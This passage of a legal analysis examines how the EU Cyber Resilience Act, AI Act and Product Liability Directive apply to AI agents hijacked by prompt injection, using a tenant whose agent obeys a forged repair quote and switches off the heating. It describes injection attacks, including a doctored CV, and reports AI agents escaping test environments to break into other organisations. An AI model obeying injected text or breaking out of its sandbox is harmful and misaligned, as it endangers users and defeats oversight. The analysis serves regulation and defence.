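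After the sale, the manufacturer must keep a list of the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and give outsiders a way to report them. This support must last as long as people can be expected to use the product, and at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. When setting the support period, the integrator may consider how long the makers of core components support them, but that doesn't lower the five-year minimum. Model companies often retire a model in less than five years, and the integrator would then have to move the agent to a new model and test it again.

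Whether such a change makes the agent a new product in law depends partly on who makes the change. According to the March draft, a major change that an outside cloud provider makes to its own service isn't a substantial modification of the manufacturer's product. So the US company could replace the model behind its service without triggering a new conformity assessment, although the integrator might have to revise its risk assessment. A change by the integrator is more likely to count as a substantial modification. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that materially alters data flows or adds interfaces reachable from outside, in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee. Connecting the agent to a payment service could fit that description.

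Before selling a product, the manufacturer must show that it meets the CRA's requirements. Most manufacturers may assess this themselves, but Annex III lists "important" products with stricter procedures, including general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes. Orrick explains that only a product's core functionality determines whether it is on the list. An agent that mainly runs the home might therefore be listed, while one that mainly handles rent and paperwork might not. The integrator can assess a listed agent without an outside body only by applying a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has officially recognised for the purpose. As of 27 July 2026, the EU hadn't recognised any for the CRA, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

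Authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Annex I or of the manufacturer's main duties. When setting a fine, they must take the company's size into account. According to the recitals, member states should consider spending the revenue on cybersecurity, for example on training specialists.

### Is susceptibility to injection a vulnerability?

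Much of this depends on the meaning of "vulnerability". CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* gives the CRA's definition as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent that obeys a stranger's email easily fits this definition. "Susceptibility" doesn't require a programming error, and someone who sends a forged quote to take control of a boiler is plainly a threat. Security practice supports this reading, since EchoLeak received a severity score, as an ordinary software flaw would.

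The Act's definition of a vulnerability does not require that a weakness be unique to one product or that it can be fixed. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the definition by arguing that this property is a limitation of all language models or that nobody knows how to remove it.

The model is a component, and the integrator can't repair its tendency to mistake text for orders. But the integrator can quickly fix a tool executor that passes on an order to switch off the heating in frost, because that weakness is in its own product. The March draft similarly requires a manufacturer to report a flaw to the component's maker if the flaw is in the component itself, but not if it arises only from how the manufacturer combined the component with other code.

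No official text settles whether an agent's susceptibility to prompt injection is a vulnerability under the CRA, but the wording of the definition favours treating it as one, and a careful integrator would assume that it is. The Commission has said that it may later issue guidance on how the CRA fits together with the AI Act, which has its own cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems.

Annex I requires manufacturers to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", which is difficult if prompt injection counts as one. Under the draft, a vulnerability is known if it appears in a public database, if the manufacturer's own tests or a researcher revealed it, or if reliable media reported it prominently. Prompt injection has been in the news for years. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions, and the theft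 from the crypto wallet linked to Grok took place under such conditions.

On a strict reading, no company could then legally sell an installed agent that reads text from strangers. The rule's wording and the Commission's refusal to accept cost as an excuse give this reading some support. It goes further than David C's advice, since it would rule out even an agent that only drafts replies.

The risk-based reading relies on the rule's opening words, under which the requirement applies "on the basis of" the manufacturer's risk assessment and "where applicable". In the March draft, the Commission calls it a risk-based obligation and leaves the manufacturer to decide whether it can securely supply the product, given the vulnerability's severity, exploitability and potential impact. A report that a vulnerability is exploitable doesn't prove that it is exploitable in a particular product. Similarly,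 under the final guidance as Orrick summarises it, some cybersecurity risk may remain because no one can eliminate it entirely, as long as the manufacturer has dealt with it sufficiently.

The risk-based reading is better because it gives effect to the introductory words, which the strict reading ignores, but it is still demanding. If an agent can only read mail and draft replies for a person to send, a successful injection does limited harm, and the integrator can probably justify selling it. It is hard to justify selling an agent that reads the same mail and can switch off a boiler without any check, when a few lines of code would prevent the worst outcome. An agent that makes payments falls between these two cases, because the safeguard depends on a person noticing the wrong recipient.

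### Reporting within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it introduces, or could introduce, malicious code.

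| Step | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

A successful injection attack can be reportable even if susceptibility to injection isn't a vulnerability. In the tenant's case, the agent lost control of the heating, the payments and the identity papers, which are surely important functions and sensitive data. The attack is therefore a severe incident, whether or not hidden instructions in plain English count as "malicious code".

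The clock starts when the integrator becomes aware of the attack, meaning that an initial assessment has given it a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an attack has compromised its product. The manager's first phone call doesn't start the clock, but the integrator must begin the assessment immediately. If the logs contain the forged quote followed by the command to the boiler, it may reach that certainty within an hour. Without proper logs, it might spend days working out whether the agent had just made a mistake.

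Many injection findings don't trigger the reporting duty. SCHUTZWERK reports two examples that the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, gave in a webinar on 8 September 2026. A published attack method isn't active exploitation if nobody has observed its use, and a ransomware attack on a customer isn't automatically a severe incident if it can't affect the product's security. By the same logic, the weakness Blue41 found in Bunq's assistant would not have been reportable, because no attacker was known to have used it at the time. A web page with hidden instructions that an agent reads but ignores wouldn't be reportable either.

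The integrator has to report a weakness in the US company's model only if attackers exploit it in the integrator's own product. Even if they exploit it only elsewhere, the integrator must deal with the weakness and tell the US company about it, unless the company already knows. The US company has no reporting duty under the CRA for a service that only gives access to its model.

The manufacturer must also warn the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. This could be the most useful part of the duty for agents, since identical agents tend to fail in the same way. An early warning would let other property managers disconnect the mailbox before the forged quote reaches them.

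Companies file reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes them to the responsible national response team. The platform opened on 11 September. SCHUTZWERK reports that, according to the BSI, registration and submission take a few minutes, and ENISA plans no automated interface for now. According to the guide at cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform's first version doesn't record when the manufacturer became aware, although the deadlines run from that moment, so a company has to prove the time from its own records. Reports go to authorities and not to the public, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone has yet reported an injection attack.

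The reporting duty covers products that were already on the market, and it continues after support for a product ends. Small companies and microenterprises can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to send the warning.

### Does AI make the assessment go out of date?

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that AI has undermined the CRA before most of it applies. The paper is about AI agents that find and exploit flaws in other products, not about prompt injection. Under the CRA, a manufacturer assesses conformity when it first supplies a product, and again only after a substantial modification. Mayoral-Vilches thinks this makes sense only if the flaws known on the day of first supply are a good guide to those that attackers can find soon afterwards.

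AI agents make finding vulnerabilities fast and cheap, so a product can pass every check and become easy to attack a week later, although nobody has changed it. Mayoral-Vilches cites data on 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. A duty to fix flaws without delay doesn't protect users if attackers are already exploiting those flaws on the day of disclosure. The reporting duty also becomes less effective, because it is based on the assumption that exploitation is rare enough to stand out.

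Mayoral-Vilches concedes that the CRA copes better with the number of flaws. It never required manufacturers to fix every flaw, so they can concentrate on the most dangerous ones and document their reasons. For the rest, Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous checking by defensive AI agents, which the paper tested on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. The author works at Alias Robotics, which develops such agents, and has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

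The Commission's March draft makes the problem somewhat worse by treating all copies of a software version as placed on the market on the day the manufacturer first offers it. A property manager who downloads the agent two years later gets a product that the integrator assessed against the vulnerabilities known when that version was first offered.

The manufacturer's duties continue after that day. Throughout the support period, it must handle new vulnerabilities and update the risk assessment where applicable. If it has reason to believe that the product no longer meets the requirements of Annex I, it must correct the product immediately, or withdraw or recall it where appropriate. According to Orrick, under the final guidance manufacturers should also review their tests in light of new threats rather than just repeat the same test at intervals. An integrator that learned of a new way to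 take over its agent couldn't use last year's assessment as a defence.

The continuing duty to repair answers the criticism that the CRA relies on a one-time certificate, but not the point about speed, because users are still exposed if an attack comes before the repair. For prompt injection, limits in the tool executor, such as the frost rule, reduce that exposure, and Annex I already requires manufacturers to reduce the impact of incidents.

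### The tenant's case under the CRA

Suppose the tenants installed the agent as an app. If the pipes burst in February 2027, the integrator only has to report the attack and warn its other customers. If it first supplied the agent in mid-December 2027 and the pipes burst before the new year, all the duties apply. An authority would then ask to see the risk assessment. An assessment that overlooked forged mail would be deficient, but one that identified it and left the boiler unprotected would be worse for the integrator, because it would show that the company knew of the danger.

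The heating system is also a product with its own manufacturer. The March draft mentions the risk that intruders send malicious commands to a device through its back-end systems, and suggests that the device should authenticate remote commands. Authentication wouldn't have protected the tenant, because the agent's credentials were valid. A minimum temperature built into the heating controls would have, regardless of who sent the command.

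The property manager has almost no duties under the CRA, which covers making and supplying products rather than only using them. Connecting the mailbox, the boiler and the rent account to one agent may have been careless, but it doesn't breach the CRA if the product was designed for such connections. The manager may count as a distributor because it passes the app on to tenants. It would then have to make certain checks on the app's compliance. It would take on the manufacturer's full duties if it marketed the app under its own name, and could take on at least some of them if it substantially modified the app before supplying it.

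The tenant can complain to the authority but has no claim for damages under the CRA. From 11 December 2027, consumer organisations will be able to bring representative actions in court over breaches of the CRA that harm consumers collectively. To recover the cost of the furniture, the tenant needs to claim under the PLD. Proof that the integrator breached a security requirement can help show that the agent was defective.

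## The AI Act: duties of model providers, system providers and deployers

The AI Act applies to an agent whether people install it or open it in a browser, so it also covers the browser-based agents that usually fall outside the CRA. Its requirements depend mainly on what the agent is for, and few apply to most office and household agents.

### Two layers of rules

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models and AI systems separately. The US company's language model is a general-purpose model because it can competently perform many different tasks. The agent built on it is an AI system. The integrator has to meet the rules for systems even if the US company complies with the rules for models.

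The AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, even for free. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority for non-private purposes. The property manager is therefore a deployer, but the tenant isn't. If the manager's IT department had built the agent, the manager would be both provider and deployer.

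The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority over general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, extends the AI Office's authority to most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the model, and to systems built into very large online platforms. The AI Office would therefore supervise an assistant like the one that helped people take over Instagram accounts. In the tenant's case, the AI Office would supervise the US company, and a national authority would supervise the integrator and the manager.

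### What the model provider owes

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy and the maximum length of its inputs. The list doesn't include susceptibility to prompt injection, such as how often the model follows instructions hidden in an email, but the general duty should cover it because it is an important limitation. The duty should also cover a provider's practice of diverting some requests to a weaker model, as happened in Anthropic's coding test. Providers of free, open-source models don't owe integrators this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

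The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it in tests
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats

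Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists several, including cyberattacks, nuclear or biological incidents, models escaping human control, damage to fundamental rights and "harmful manipulation". The last term refers to models manipulating people, so it doesn't cover attacks that manipulate a model. Burst pipes in one flat are not a systemic risk. An injection that worked on thousands of agents built on the same model might be, but the Commission's list doesn't mention it.

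A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive precautions against misuse and cyberattacks. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to property within 15 days. Signing the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

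### Which agents are high-risk

Most of the Act's requirements for systems apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk because of its use or because it is a safety component of certain products.

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and essential services. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but not one that processes invoices and triggers payments, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. They conclude that a customer service agent that issues refunds mainly has to meet transparency rules, unless it is part of credit or insurance decisions. A provider may decide that an agent with a listed use isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment, and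 it can't use this exception if the agent profiles people.

Annex III's list of high-risk uses doesn't depend on how many tools an agent has or how easily a stranger can send it text. An agent that only ranks CVs can be high-risk, while the tenant's agent, with access to a boiler, a bank account and identity papers, is not. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of heating only as part of critical infrastructure, such as a district heating network, so the boiler in one flat falls outside it.

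The product route is less clear. It covers an AI system intended as a safety component of a product under listed EU safety legislation, if that product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. A gas boiler can meet those conditions. Since the July 2026 amendment, systems used only for purposes such as convenience don't count as safety components, but a system still counts if its failure "would endanger health and safety". The tenant's lawyer would have a weak argument that this covers the agent. A tenant without heating in a frost might fall ill, but the integrator supplies the agent as a separate service for managing a tenancy, not as a component of the boiler. Even if the argument succeeded, the high-risk duties for such products don't start until 2 August 2028.

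### What the provider of a high-risk agent must do

Suppose an integrator sells an agent that screens job applications, and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the agent to rank them first. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be resilient against outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a description that fits the doctored CV even though the article doesn't name prompt injection.

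A system can be resilient without being immune to every attack. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These duties are easier to reconcile with an unsolved weakness than the CRA's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is. But the integrator can't just warn employers about hidden text if a better design would reduce the danger.

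The integrator must also test the agent against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it set in advance. For prompt injection, a threshold could be the maximum success rate for an adaptive attacker over a defined number of attempts, though the Act sets no figure. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity the provider has tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. An employer would then receive the kind of information in Anthropic's system card, but for the complete agent and not just the model.

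Nannini and colleagues argue that any technical standard for this part of the Act must cover how the agent's architecture limits its privileges from outside the language model. This is consistent with the tests in which permission checks in ordinary code stopped attacks that the model alone didn't. If the agent is also a product under the CRA and meets that law's security requirements, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. An integrator whose agent runs only in a browser usually can't rely on this, because the CRA doesn't cover the agent.

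Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and monitor operation. For an agent, this should mean recording at least what it read and which tools it used, though the Act doesn't specify this. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the agent effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. The more autonomous the agent and the greater the risk, the stronger the oversight has to be. The stop function must bring the system to "a halt in a safe state". Defining that state takes some thought when an agent controls physical equipment, because switching the equipment off can be unsafe, as with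 a heating system during a frost.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk agent to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that tells a junior assistant to approve 300 rankings an hour would struggle to meet the oversight duty.

The deployer must monitor the agent and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the authority and either the provider or the distributor. It must also report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

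The deployer has to ensure that input data is relevant and representative only to the extent that it controls that data. An employer doesn't control what applicants write in their CVs, so this duty gives little protection against injected text. The duties to monitor the system and suspend its use give more protection, since an employer that notices several manipulated CVs can't simply keep using the system as before.

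### When a deployer or integrator becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to another company if that company:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

Changing a system's purpose is probably the easiest way to become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing. If the property manager asked the tenant's agent to read applicants' bank statements and assess their creditworthiness, the manager would become such a provider. The manager would then have to document, test and certify software it didn't write.

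The integrator would no longer count as the provider of that system, but under the amended Article 25 it would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It would owe none of this if it had clearly specified, even in a single sentence of its terms of use, that its agent is not to be changed into a high-risk system. The manager would then have all the provider's duties and no right to the integrator's help.

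A modification is substantial if the provider's original conformity assessment didn't foresee it and it changes the intended purpose or affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. An employer might make one by connecting a screening agent to its email so that the agent sends rejections without anyone's approval. An integrator that expects to replace the model regularly can plan for this in the original assessment. According to Nannini and colleagues, it is unclear when drift in an agent's behaviour during use stops being expected adaptation and becomes a substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace that drift.

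These role changes always involve a high-risk system, so a property manager that puts its own brand on the tenant's agent doesn't take on the high-risk duties. At most it becomes the provider of an ordinary system, with duties such as telling tenants that they are dealing with AI.

The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its model, tools and other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The EU's amending regulation explicitly added AI models to this rule and introduced fines for breaching it. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not. The Act doesn't require the agreement to specify who pays when an attack succeeds.

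### What applies in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Even those for the uses in Annex III don't start until December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The reasons given in the amending regulation for the postponement are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The law firm Steptoe stresses that the amendment didn't suspend the prohibitions or the duties for general-purpose models, both of which already applied.

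| Duty | Who has it | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Inform integrators about the model | Providers of general-purpose models | Yes, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Assess systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | Yes, with the same extension for older models |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Providers of systems that interact with people | Yes |
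| Support staff knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers | Yes |
| Resist attacks, keep logs, allow human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | No |
| Follow instructions, oversee, monitor | Deployers of high-risk systems | No |

Only one duty in the table, supporting staff knowledge of AI, now requires an ordinary deployer to do anything about manipulation. The property manager should at least make sure its staff know that a repair quote can contain instructions for the agent. But the amendment softened this duty, and companies needn't guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of knowledge.

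Some high-risk agents may remain exempt from the high-risk requirements even after December 2027. An integrator that lawfully supplies the first copy of its screening agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same type without meeting those requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption also covers deployers of that agent. Integrators update agents so often that many will eventually lose the exemption. The regulation leaves open whether replacing only the agent's underlying model is a significant change of design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

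### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers designed to escalate: the Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these talks don't resolve its concerns.

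The first test came after AI agents got out of test environments over the summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's broke into three other organisations. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) calls the requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

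In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

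The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expect proceedings in December or January.

The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers what happened in these tests. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of Article 2 suggests two further arguments for the Commission, because the exemption doesn't cover tests of a model already on the market or "testing in real world conditions". The second argument is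 harder to make, since neither company meant to test its agents on other organisations' systems.

The Commission's decision will have little bearing on the tenant's integrator, because the inquiries concern model makers and no outsider had manipulated these agents. Until the high-risk duties begin to apply, authorities can't enforce the Act's requirements on resistance to attack, logging or oversight against anyone who builds or uses an agent.

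### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits conventional AI much better than agents. In their view, it is based on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when its provider supplies it, its risks stay fairly stable, and responsibility can be divided among companies with distinct roles. These assumptions hold less well for agents, which act through other companies' tools, adapt as they work, and depend on a model provider, an integrator and a deployer who each know only part of what the agent does.

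Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked, and ended the month at a loss. A later version did much better at Anthropic, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices people manipulated it through ordinary conversation, and it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) poorly suited to such failures, though robustness comes closest. They also doubt that its human oversight rules suit agents, since companies use agents so that people don't have to watch each step.

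Nannini and colleagues take a more favourable view of the Act's design. They see no need for a separate legal category, since an agent already meets the definition of an AI system. They argue that planning and tool use amplify risks that the Act already addresses in principle. To work out which duties apply, an integrator should list its agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

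*Regulating AI Agents* is less optimistic about putting this into practice. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the main surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late for the working draft of the cybersecurity standard. The paper also cites the think tank The Future Society, which concluded that the standards would probably fail to fully address the risks from agents. Two of the paper's three authors work there, so this conclusion isn't independent support for their argument.

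The Act's definition of an AI system covers agents, as Nannini and colleagues say, but the duties that would have helped the tenant apply only to high-risk systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on its powers. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III, and the criteria include how autonomously a system acts, whether its effects are reversible and whether the people affected are in a weak position. All three could count in favour of adding agents that deal with tenants for a property manager. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so covering general property management would probably need new legislation.

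The 2026 amendment partly addresses the criticism about divided knowledge by requiring model providers to agree in writing on what they will share, but this helps only integrators of high-risk agents.

### The tenant's case under the AI Act

Suppose the pipes burst in February 2027. The US company had to give the integrator adequate information about its model. It may have breached Article 53 if it concealed how easily hidden instructions could control the model, but it probably complied if it disclosed this, even though the model obeyed the forged quote. The integrator had to tell the tenants that they were dealing with AI, but doing so would not have prevented the loss of heating. The manager had to support its staff's knowledge of AI.

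The position would be much the same at the end of December 2027, because the high-risk duties for Annex III uses would apply by then but would not cover this agent. The integrator could have left out the frost rule, kept no useful logs and allowed payments without confirmation, all without breaching the AI Act. The tenant would therefore find the CRA more useful when looking for a broken safety rule to support a claim.

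The tenant can complain to the national authority about a suspected breach, but the Act gives no right to damages. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some claims for compensation easier, but later withdrew it. The AI Act leaves existing rights to compensation intact, so the tenant can still sue under the PLD.

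## The Product Liability Directive: who can claim, for which harm, against whom

Even if the tenant can prove that the agent was defective and caused the damage, the PLD, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), allows a claim only if the agent is a product, and then only against certain companies and for certain kinds of loss.

### Software is a product, information is not

Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the previous directive, from 1985 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Article 4 of the new one, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes software in its definition of a product. According to explanatory recital 13, it makes no difference whether the software sits on a device, runs in the cloud or reaches the customer as an online service. The PLD therefore covers the browser-only agent that usually falls outside the CRA.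 The recital also counts providers of AI systems under the AI Act as manufacturers, even if their systems aren't high-risk.

Information, however, is not a product, so the PLD doesn't apply to the content of media files or e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". According to *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024), AI companies might argue that a model's output is information and therefore excluded. They could rely on the Krone judgment, in which the EU Court of Justice held that wrong health advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. In the tenant's case, the US company would point out that its model only produced a short text asking for the heating to be turned off.

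This argument works best for a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot how to thaw a pipe and follows bad advice is in much the same position as a newspaper reader, because they read the text and decide what to do. In the tenant's flat, the model wrote its request in a form that the tool executor could run, and the heating went off without anyone reading the request. Recital 13 says that software can cause damage "through its execution", which fits what happened here.

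Bertuzzi gives two more reasons why the argument may fail. The Krone case was about a product, not a component, and a model could count as a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The PLD treats a related service as a component, which doesn't have to be a product itself. Germany's federal government explains in the reasons for its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that services aren't products, but that a service's provider is liable if the product's manufacturer connected the service to the product or agreed to the connection. The US company would therefore gain little by proving that its output is information, or even that its model isn't a product. The integrator can hardly use the argument, since its own software sent the command to the boiler.

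### The integrator and the model provider

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, and in the tenant's case the manufacturer is the integrator. The integrator is also liable for damage caused by a defective component that it built in or connected, or that someone else added with its consent. The tenant therefore doesn't have to find out whether the model was too easy to trick or the integrator's code too permissive. The PLD has no exemption for small manufacturers.

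The model provider is liable alongside the integrator if the model was defective and made the agent defective, and if the integrator connected the model to the agent or agreed to the connection. The last condition is easy to show because the integrator chose the model. Recital 17 gives a voice assistant that controls other products as an example of a related service, and a model that turns messages into commands for a boiler is similar. Showing that the model was defective is harder because every available model can be tricked. If both companies are liable, the tenant can demand the full amount from either.

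The model provider might reply that the integrator caused the defect by altering the model, for instance by training it further on its own data. Bertuzzi considers this a possible defence, but only if the change happened outside the model provider's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, and the US company can update a model on its own servers at any time. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told Bertuzzi that this concept of control ignores that companies deploy software in various ways and keep developing it, and that its features depend on how people use it. The objection is stronger when the integrator has downloaded the model, because the model provider can publish a new version but can't make anyone install it.

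The tenant may find it hard to enforce a judgment against a company in the US. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the PLD also makes the importer and the authorised representative liable. An importer is a company that places a product from a non-EU country on the EU market. This definition fits physical goods such as thermostats better than a model used online, and there may be no importer if the US company sells access directly to the integrator.

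An authorised representative is a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. The AI Act requires most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint one. That representative seems to fit the PLD's definition, although it could argue that the PLD means only representatives appointed under product safety law. A European subsidiary that sells access to the model under the group's name is another possible defendant. The engineering association VDMA reports in *Product Liability* that the EU Court of Justice also treats a company as a manufacturer if it sells a product under the same name and logo as the actual manufacturer.

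All this matters less in the tenant's case because the integrator is in the EU and is liable for the whole agent. It would matter a great deal if the integrator went bankrupt after hundreds of its agents had acted on the same forged quote.

### Connectors that the customer adds

Many agents can be extended with plug-ins or connectors from other companies. Suppose the integrator had sold the agent without heating control, and the property manager had added a connector for the boiler. If the connector is defective, the integrator is liable for that defect only if the connection was within its control, meaning it made the connection itself or consented to it.

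According to recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting a component. An integrator that offers an open interface is therefore not responsible for every connector that others write for it. The German federal government concludes that in such cases only the component's maker is liable, if the component is itself a product. A connector normally qualifies because it is software.

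An integrator can consent to a connector even if the customer installs it. Recital 50 gives the example of a manufacturer that presents a smart television as including a video application, although the buyer has to download the application from another company's website. The manufacturer is liable for defects in the application, alongside the company that made it. An integrator that advertises an agent with heating control and then sends customers elsewhere for the connector is likewise liable for defects in the connector.

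A catalogue of connectors inside the agent is a harder case. A plain list of compatible brands is probably just a recommendation. An integrator that tests each connector and admits only those it approves looks more like it is authorising them. The rule may therefore discourage integrators from running checks that would make their customers safer.

The same rule applies to the boiler's manufacturer. It doesn't consent to the agent just by giving the boiler an interface, so it isn't liable for the agent's defects. But it is liable if its own heating controls are defective, for instance because they accept a command that lets the pipes freeze.

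Adding a connector doesn't excuse the integrator for defects in the agent itself. If the connector passed on the command correctly and the problem was that the agent obeyed a forged quote, the integrator is liable as before. Courts must also consider how other products can foreseeably affect the agent, and recital 32 gives smart homes as an example.

### When the property manager becomes a manufacturer

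Article 8 doesn't list a company that only uses a product as a defendant. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser doesn't become a manufacturer, but remains liable under the existing rules for mistakes in the letters. The property manager likewise isn't liable under the PLD for connecting too much to the agent, even if that was careless. The tenant would have to claim against the manager under the tenancy agreement or in negligence, and the PLD leaves such claims intact.

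If the manager counts as a distributor of the app, it is liable only if the tenant can't identify a manufacturer or another liable company in the EU, asks the manager to name one, and gets no answer within a month. A distributor can also satisfy the request by naming its own supplier. Here the manager only has to name the integrator.

The manager loses this protection if it puts its own brand on the app. Anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on a product is treated as one, and recital 36 extends this to a company that lets someone else apply its name. Although rebranding this agent has few consequences under the AI Act, it makes the manager strictly liable under the PLD for software it didn't write.

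A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's consent and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety law determines which changes are substantial. If it sets no threshold, the PLD applies its own test, which has two parts:

- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
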